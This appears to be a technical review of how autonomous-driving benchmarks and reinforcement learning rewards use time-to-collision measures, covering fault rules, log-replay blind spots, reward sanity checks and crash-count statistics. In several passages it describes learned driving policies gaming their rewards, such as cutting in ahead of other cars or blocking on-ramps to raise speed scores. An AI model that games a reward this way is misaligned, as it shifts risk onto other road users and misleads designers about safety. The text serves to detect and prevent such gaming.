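Driving benchmarks also specify whose risk counts, usually through a rule about fault. *NAVSIM* ignores collisions that aren't the ego vehicle's fault under its rules, and other benchmarks have adopted variations of this approach.

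In the version that Li and colleagues describe in the appendix to *FlowR2A*, a collision is at fault in three cases:

- The front of the ego vehicle hits something.
- The ego vehicle hits a stopped object.
- The contact is from the side while the ego vehicle is in more than one lane or off the drivable area.

The TTC subscore uses the same rules. A plan fails it if the simulator's one-second, constant-speed projection leads to an at-fault collision. The subscore therefore counts vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that the ego vehicle is about to drive into, and some that it is about to sideswipe. It doesn't count a follower about to rear-end the ego vehicle. It also skips objects the ego vehicle has already hit and steps in which the ego vehicle is stationary.

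*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for policies trained by playing against copies of themselves, is stricter about lane changes. The ego vehicle is at fault if it is drifting sideways across lanes when another vehicle hits it from behind. It is also always at fault for contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests reactions to sudden hazards, keeps most of the *NAVSIM* rules but also treats the ego vehicle as at fault for side contact with a pedestrian or cyclist while it is moving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the ego vehicle is at fault for a collision only if it is moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

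| Is the ego vehicle at fault? | *NAVSIM* | *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | *ReactBench-AD* | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It drives into a vehicle ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It brakes hard in its lane and the follower hits it | No | No | No | No |
| A vehicle hits it from behind during a lane change | No | Yes | No | No |
| It touches a cyclist with its side while moving within its lane | No | Yes | Yes | Covers vehicles only |

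None of the four sets of rules counts a rear-end crash after unnecessary hard braking. Even the strictest stops counting a cut-in once the ego vehicle has settled in its new lane, although the car behind may still be braking to avoid it.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* defines a total collision rate, an at-fault collision rate, and a measure of severity for at-fault crashes. Subtracting the at-fault rate from the total roughly estimates how often others run into the policy's vehicles. More papers could report this easy check.

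### What log replay hides

The fault rules are justified because, in log replay, a follower keeps to its recorded motion even if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did. Without an exemption, the score would penalize the ego vehicle for the simulator's failure to make the follower react.

In the three-vehicle example, suppose the recorded follower kept a steady 25 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² until it matches the lead vehicle's speed, the replayed follower hits it after 2.3 seconds. With braking at 3 m/s², the collision comes after 3.2 seconds. Both collisions fall within the four seconds that *NAVSIM* simulates, but the exemption excludes them from the score. TTC to the lead vehicle also never drops below 1 second, so both plans get full marks for collisions and TTC. The comfort subscore may penalize the harder braking, but it doesn't account for the follower.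 Because the traffic is replayed, the benchmark can't measure how hard a real follower would have had to brake.

Log replay also can't show the ego vehicle forcing other road users to yield, because they repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. If the policy cuts in front of a cyclist who has the right of way, the recorded cyclist rides on. The plan scores zero if the front of the ego vehicle hits the cyclist, but it may pass if the cyclist runs into the vehicle's side or rear. A few tenths of a second can determine which collision occurs.

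The second version of the benchmark adds another exemption. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this version ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed the same one. This avoids punishing reasonable behaviour, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But the filter works on whole subscores. If the human failed TTC by following a van too closely, a policy that fails TTC in the same scene by heading for a pedestrian also passes, provided it doesn't hit anyone.

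These omissions matter more now that researchers train on the scores. Li and colleagues tripled the weight of the TTC subscore when their model chose among its own plans. The TTC result rose from 96.0 to 97.1, and progress fell from 90.1 to 88.0. The model evidently chose slower plans, but we can't tell from the scores whether it slowed down early and gently or late and hard in front of somebody.

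Simulated traffic that reacts solves only part of the problem. A simulated follower that is always attentive brakes in time to avoid a crash, and the hard braking goes unnoticed unless someone measures it. Such measures already exist for other purposes. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) counts vehicles with a risky TTC towards an automated vehicle ahead of them to judge whether the simulated traffic behaves well. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates automated vehicles partly by how much disturbance each one passes on to its nearest follower.

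### How much evidence there is

None of the experiments discussed here measures how the risk to other road users changes when a policy trained with a forward-only TTC penalty is retrained with a term for those users. Such an experiment may exist, but for now the argument that these penalties shift risk rests on calculation and indirect evidence.

Some of the indirect evidence is quite strong. Arbabi and colleagues tested merging with a fixed rule instead of a learner, and low thresholds made a car on the main road brake hard in almost half the drives. This shows that a merging vehicle can often complete its manoeuvre while putting another vehicle at risk.

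Cao and colleagues provide weaker evidence from the other direction. Their learned safeguard, which takes over from a driving policy in an emergency, receives a constant reward for every step without a collision and no reward after a collision, whichever vehicle caused it. Its inputs include the positions of vehicles up to 100 metres ahead and behind. In 90,000 simulated tests, it had significantly fewer collisions than safeguards based on the current state of traffic, including one based on RSS that could only brake. The simulated drivers were set to aim for following gaps of just 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, which makes sudden braking dangerous. Avoiding the vehicles behind may therefore explain some of the improvement, but so may the learned safeguard's ability to steer and the different conditions under which it intervened.

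Crash reports are consistent with this but hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe rear-end collisions as the most common type of accident and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead as a frequent cause. Companies that test automated vehicles in California have long had to report collisions to the state, and many of the reports describe a human driver hitting the automated vehicle from behind. One would expect this if the automated vehicles brake harder or more often than the drivers behind them anticipate.

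Automated test vehicles can be expected to have a high share of crashes in which they are hit from behind, for several reasons. They spend much of their time in city traffic, where rear-end bumps are common. Their operators have to report minor contacts that two human drivers might settle without telling anyone. A vehicle that rarely drives into others will also have a high share of crashes in which others drive into it, even if it gets hit no more often than a human driver. A fair comparison needs the number of rear-end crashes per kilometre for automated and human drivers, on similar roads and with the same reporting rules.

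Outsiders could not trace even a higher rear-end crash rate per kilometre to a TTC penalty, because companies generally don't publish their rewards and outsiders can't tell whether a vehicle learned to brake from a reward, copied human drivers or followed a hand-written rule. The most useful public data would be the vehicle's speed and its distance to the traffic ahead in the seconds before each rear-end crash. Anyone could then calculate how hard the vehicle needed to brake and compare that with how hard it braked.

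## Testing a policy trained on a surrogate measure

Unlike outsiders, a policy's designer has the reward and the simulator and can retrain the policy, so they can find out whether a TTC penalty made the driving safer or only improved the TTC figures. The table lists six tests in the order a designer would run them.

| Test | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Report the true return and the shaped return separately | The policy gains on the penalty and loses on outcomes |
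| Retrain without the term | Something other than the term caused the improvement |
| Count collisions, and compute a measure that the reward leaves out | The policy avoids low TTC without avoiding crashes |
| Sweep the threshold | The result holds at one threshold only, or the policy hovers just above it |
| Record risk for every road user | The risk has moved to followers, cyclists or pedestrians |
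| Repeat with traffic that reacts | The policy depends on other vehicles repeating recorded motion |

### Why better TTC figures are weak evidence

In their 2019 car-following study, Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on 938 of their recorded events and kept the other 403 for testing. They went through the training events 60 times and chose the version of the policy with the highest average reward on the test events. They then evaluated it by minimum TTC, headway and jerk, the same three quantities that made up the reward used to train and select it. They report no collision count.

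Selecting on the test events probably did little harm, since the policy earned about the same reward on both sets. The bigger problem is that the TTC result is weak evidence of safety. The trained policy had far fewer low-TTC events than the human drivers did, but a policy could also achieve that by matching the lead vehicle's speed and then tailgating, or by braking hard whenever the gap began to close. Training a policy to raise TTC will usually raise TTC whether or not the policy crashes less, so the improvement mainly shows that the learning algorithm worked.

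The headway of 1 to 2 seconds is limited evidence of safe driving. Although the reward includes headway, the result still describes how the policy drove, and it rules out extreme tailgating. But the simulator had no following vehicle, so the test could not show any harm to one.

### Checking the reward itself

Some flaws in the reward are visible before training. Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks in 2021, and five of them matter most for surrogate terms: unsafe shaping, preference order, missing attributes, redundant attributes and learnable loopholes.

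To check for unsafe shaping, the designer marks every reward term that describes how to drive rather than what the drive achieved. Each marked term then needs either a shaping method with a known guarantee or a persuasive argument that it is harmless. Potential-based shaping meets this requirement, and so does shaping that ends before training does. For example, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. A designer could similarly fade out a TTC penalty. An ordinary TTC penalty at full weight fails the check unless the designer can defend it as the measure of an outcome.

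In a 2021 review, 13 of 19 papers on automated driving used reward shaping. Of the eight examined closely, none separated the shaping terms from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

The check on preference order compares a vehicle that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second outcome. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine rewards, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. Even under the stricter one, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US would earn a higher return by driving than by staying parked.

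A surrogate penalty can improve the result of this check without making the reward any stricter about crashes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked vehicle 0 and a crash −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but driving still beats parking on average as long as fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash. If every drive, including the one that crashes, also loses 4 points to ordinary moments of low TTC, the limit falls to one in ten, although the crash penalty hasn't changed. If each drive loses 11 points instead, parking beats even a successful drive. The designer should therefore check the true reward alone first, and then with the surrogate penalty added.

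Knox and colleagues treat missing and redundant attributes as warnings that a reward may be flawed. An outcome that the reward leaves out, such as a follower's emergency stop, does not affect the policy's score. Redundancy is easy to overlook with surrogates because many of them use the same gap and closing speed. For example, a reward that includes both TTC and DRAC penalises late braking twice, so its effective weight on late braking is higher than either weight suggests.

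### The loophole test

When a trained policy does something undesirable, the designer needs to know whether the reward encouraged it. Knox and colleagues suggest computing the return for the observed drive, changing the drive just enough to remove the fault, and computing the return again. If the faulty drive has the higher return, the reward probably favors the fault.

Suppose a trained vehicle keeps cutting in. In one drive it travels at 25 m/s, 35 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s, and moves into the next lane 20 metres ahead of a car at 35 m/s. The car's driver reacts after one second, brakes at 6 m/s² and ends up less than 2 metres behind. The smallest change that removes the fault is to wait three seconds before moving over, by which time the car has passed. The trained vehicle keeps the same speed in both versions, so it makes the same progress. The table gives the total logarithmic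 penalty for each version, with a 7-second threshold and ten steps a second, assuming the lane change is instantaneous.

| Penalty | Cuts in at once | Waits three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| TTC ahead only | 0 | About 8 |
| TTC ahead and behind | About 48 | About 8 |

When the penalty counts only TTC to the vehicle ahead, cutting in scores about 8 points higher than waiting, because the vehicle that waits gets closer to the lorry. A larger weight on the TTC term would widen this gap, since it is the only term that differs between the two drives. When the penalty also counts TTC to the vehicle behind, waiting scores higher.

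If waiting had already earned the higher reward, changing the reward would be a mistake. The problem might instead be that the policy needs more training or that its inputs leave out the car behind.

The test covers only faults that somebody has noticed. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers they reviewed, perhaps because designers had already adjusted their reward functions to remove them. They warn that subtle loopholes, which only limit how well a policy drives, are harder to find by watching it.

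### Two returns and a second training run

After training, the designer scores the policy's drives with both the true reward and the shaped reward, which is the true reward minus the TTC penalty. Suppose a policy trained without the penalty has a true return of 90 and would lose 40 points to the penalty, while a policy trained with it has a true return of 80 and loses 10. Training with the penalty has raised the shaped return from 50 to 70 but lowered the true return, so anyone who reports only the shaped return would call the worse policy an improvement.

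Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers that used reward shaping, and only three of them reported return. Most compared policies by other metrics, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy collided often because the reward was bad or because the policy hadn't learned to maximise it.

Two returns still don't show what caused a change. To find the cause, the designer has to retrain without the term, as in the junction, town and platoon experiments. But removing a term can also alter the balance of the remaining terms. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), which trains a vision-language driving model, describes an experiment that drops a safety reward with a weight of 0.2 and raises the weight for the correct driving decision from 0.4 to 0.6 to keep the total on a comparable scale. The total rewards with and without the safety term therefore differ in two ways,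 and either could explain a change in behaviour.

A TTC penalty is zero for much of a drive, so a designer can often delete it to test its effect and leave the other weights alone. If the algorithm rescales rewards, as GRPO does, deleting the term also changes how strongly the remaining terms count, and a third version with adjusted weights would help separate the two effects. Each version needs several training runs, because chance alone can produce large differences. Few papers make all these comparisons, and Delavari and colleagues list the small set of handcrafted reward variants tested in experiments as one of the field's limitations.

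### A measure the reward leaves out

Besides counting collisions, the designer should compute at least one measure that was not used in training and that rests on a different assumption from the reward. DRAC is a poor choice for a policy trained on TTC because the two are closely related. For car following, the margin to the RSS safe distance is better because it also detects tailgating. PET is suitable for junctions.

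In an audit of driving scores, *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared driving models before and after training on benchmark scores. (This is a different Zhu from the car-following study.) The PDM score, which includes TTC, gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. When the researchers shifted 42 planned trajectories sideways so that the vehicle drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, the TTC and comfort subscores stayed the same and the average PDM score changed by only 0.00002.

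Reinforcement learning raised the PDM score of ReCogDrive, a vision-language driving model, from 0.863 to 0.905, but the model's score for driving in the right direction, which the PDM score leaves out, fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another model, NoRD, improved on both. Optimising a score therefore doesn't always damage what it leaves out, but the score alone can't show whether damage has occurred.

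A measure is no longer held out once the designer tunes the reward to improve it. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove well enough. Automated design has the same problem. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) uses a language model to write shaped driving rewards and proposes judging them by the task success rate. This is better than judging a reward by its own score, but after many rounds of selection the success rate also becomes a target, so the designer needs to reserve one measure for the final test.

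### How many crashes a test needs

A policy can exploit a surrogate measure more easily than a collision count, but a good policy has few collisions. If a policy completes n drives without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 crash-free drives.

Comparing two policies takes more. Suppose both drive the same distance, crashes are independent, and the new policy's crash rate is q times the old one's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the expected number of crashes by the old policy has to be about

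$$n_{old} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+1/q)}{(\ln q)^2}$$

| True reduction in crashes | Crashes, old policy | Crashes, new policy | Drives per policy, if the old one crashes once in 1,000 | Distance per policy, if the old one crashes once per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 49,000 | 49 million km |
| 20% | 354 | 283 | 354,000 | 354 million km |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion km |

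A simulator can run 49,000 one-minute drives, but few organisations can drive 49 million kilometres on real roads to evaluate one change to a reward. Any that did would have a newer policy before the test ended.

Surrogate measures are also used in testing because near misses are more common than crashes. Suppose a policy has 100 near misses, in which TTC falls below 1.5 seconds, for every crash. If near misses are independent, about 490 drives per policy would be enough to detect a 50% reduction in them. But a tester can infer the change in crashes from the change in near misses only if both policies have the same number of near misses per crash, and training on TTC is likely to change that number. If the new policy has 80% fewer near misses but only 10% fewer crashes, it has about 22 near misses per crash instead of 100. A tester who assumes the old ratio would wrongly report that crashes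 had fallen by 80%.

Testers can also look for crashes in deliberately difficult scenes. In the ordinary test scenes of *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, the collision rate was 4.4% for an aggressive policy, 0.5% for a normal one and 0.0% for a cautious one. The paper therefore uses a scene generator, which it trains separately against each policy because different policies may fail in different ways. A TTC term in the generator's reward helps it find crashes.

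A search that uses TTC to find failures needs far fewer drives than testing in ordinary traffic, but the crash rate in the scenes it finds does not directly measure the rate in ordinary traffic. If the policy was also trained on TTC, its remaining failures may well be ones that TTC detects late or never, so the designer should run the search with another measure too.

### Thresholds and other road users

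To sweep the threshold, the designer trains policies at several values, perhaps 2, 3, 4 and 6 seconds, and evaluates them all the same way. If collisions decrease at only one threshold, the result may be due to chance. The sweep also shows whether the policies stay just above the threshold.

The evaluation shouldn't depend on a single TTC cut-off. A policy can have fewer drives with a minimum TTC below 5 seconds than another policy but more below 1 second. Zhu and colleagues (2019) set a good example by plotting the whole distribution of minimum TTC as well as reporting the share below 5 seconds.

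Pass-or-fail scores miss changes that do not cross the threshold. Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that plans failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of their NAVSIM evaluations, so the check could hardly distinguish between models. In nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the average peak jerk of the Plan-R1 planner, but its comfort score barely changed. The TTC subscore in the PDM score is also pass or fail, so a designer who uses it should also report each plan's lowest TTC.

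The same records should cover every road user near the ego vehicle. For each one, the simulator can save its lowest TTC with the ego vehicle, its hardest braking, and the PET where their paths cross. The designer then compares the results separately for vehicles ahead, following vehicles, vehicles in other lanes, cyclists and pedestrians. An average over all of them could hide a large increase in risk for a few following vehicles if risk fell slightly for everyone else.

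The records may also need to include people who never get near the ego vehicle. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe how a reward for high average speed could lead automated vehicles to block motorway on-ramps, which would keep motorway traffic flowing well by preventing other drivers from joining it. A test that records only the vehicles on the motorway would miss the drivers stuck on the ramps.

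### Reactive traffic and changed conditions

The last test repeats the evaluation with vehicles that brake and yield in response to the policy, which vehicles in log replay can't do. A gain measured in log replay can persist in this test. In the audit by Zhu, Qu and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's overall nuPlan score by 0.034 with replayed traffic and by 0.067 with reactive traffic.

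How the simulator moves the ego vehicle can matter just as much. Zhu, Qu and colleagues ran several models in 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one version of the test, a controller steered and braked a simple car model to follow each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the vehicle exactly along the plan. Both versions replayed the traffic. The table shows how much reinforcement learning changed the PDM score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

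| Model | Controller and vehicle model | Playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

For three of the four models, the gain under the controller became a loss under playback. Training cut Qwen-Drive's road departures from 66 to 27 under the controller but raised them from 26 to 111 under playback. The harm seems to build up through repeated planning, because switching to playback lowered the score by only 0.005 when Qwen-Drive's first plan was frozen. The controller may prevent this harm by smoothing out erratic plans. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of TTC, but it gives designers good reason to repeat the final test with a different controller.

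NAVSIM evaluates a single plan per scene, which leaves out this feedback. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods' results on NAVSIM with their results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the vehicle's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. The PDM score from NAVSIM had a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The progress subscore had a correlation of 0.83, but the collision subscore had a correlation of only 0.45 because most methods scored close to the maximum on it.

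With eight methods, the 95% intervals run from roughly 0.3 to 1.0 for progress and from −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. The two could therefore be equally good predictors, and the result doesn't establish that progress matters more than safety. It does show that the collision subscore does little to distinguish methods when nearly all of them have a near-perfect one.

### Tools for validating rewards

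In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues called for an automatic framework to validate driving rewards. They found only one existing approach, the manual method of Knox and colleagues, and considered manual checks for unintended incentives impractical in a domain as complex as driving. They suggested automatically generating critical scenes as a first step. Later research has produced several useful parts of such a framework. For example, *AED* (2025) searches for diverse failures of driving policies, guided by rewards that language models write.

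Muslimani and colleagues automate the check on preference order. A person ranks pairs of drives, and their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far the reward agrees:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement.

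For example, suppose the designer ranks the four imaginary drives from the comparison of reward designs, putting the careful drive first, then the fast one, then the parked vehicle and last the clumsy drive. This ranking gives six pairs of drives.

| Reward | Pairs in agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 5 points off per close call | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum, 20 points off per close call | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
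| Potential-based shaping | 4 of 6 | 0.33 |

Potential-based shaping gets the same coefficient as progress alone because it doesn't change the ranking. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this holds in general for drives with the same distribution of starting situations. The 20-point penalty gets a perfect coefficient but is also the most likely to leave an untrained policy parked. The coefficient measures only whether a reward ranks drives correctly, so a learner may still fail to find the best drive.

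In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, participants chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The task was a small test problem unrelated to driving. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), gave people the coefficient while they adjusted reward weights. It also used the coefficient as a training objective for learning rewards from preferences, and the learned rewards captured distinct driving styles in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*.

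To repair the designer's reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a policy on it, pair that policy's drives with those of a reference policy, and collect preferences between the drives in each pair. They then learn a correction to add to the reward, mainly by lowering the reward for steps in drives that the designer's reward had ranked too high. If a TTC-trained policy cut in where a reference driver waited, and people consistently preferred waiting, the correction could penalise the cut-in.

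In experiments, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the preferences came from a statistical model, so the results don't show how well the method would repair a reward using preferences from real people, who may overlook a fault. For a time-to-collision reward, people would also need to see the road behind the automated vehicle, or they couldn't mark a drive down for what happened to the vehicle following it.
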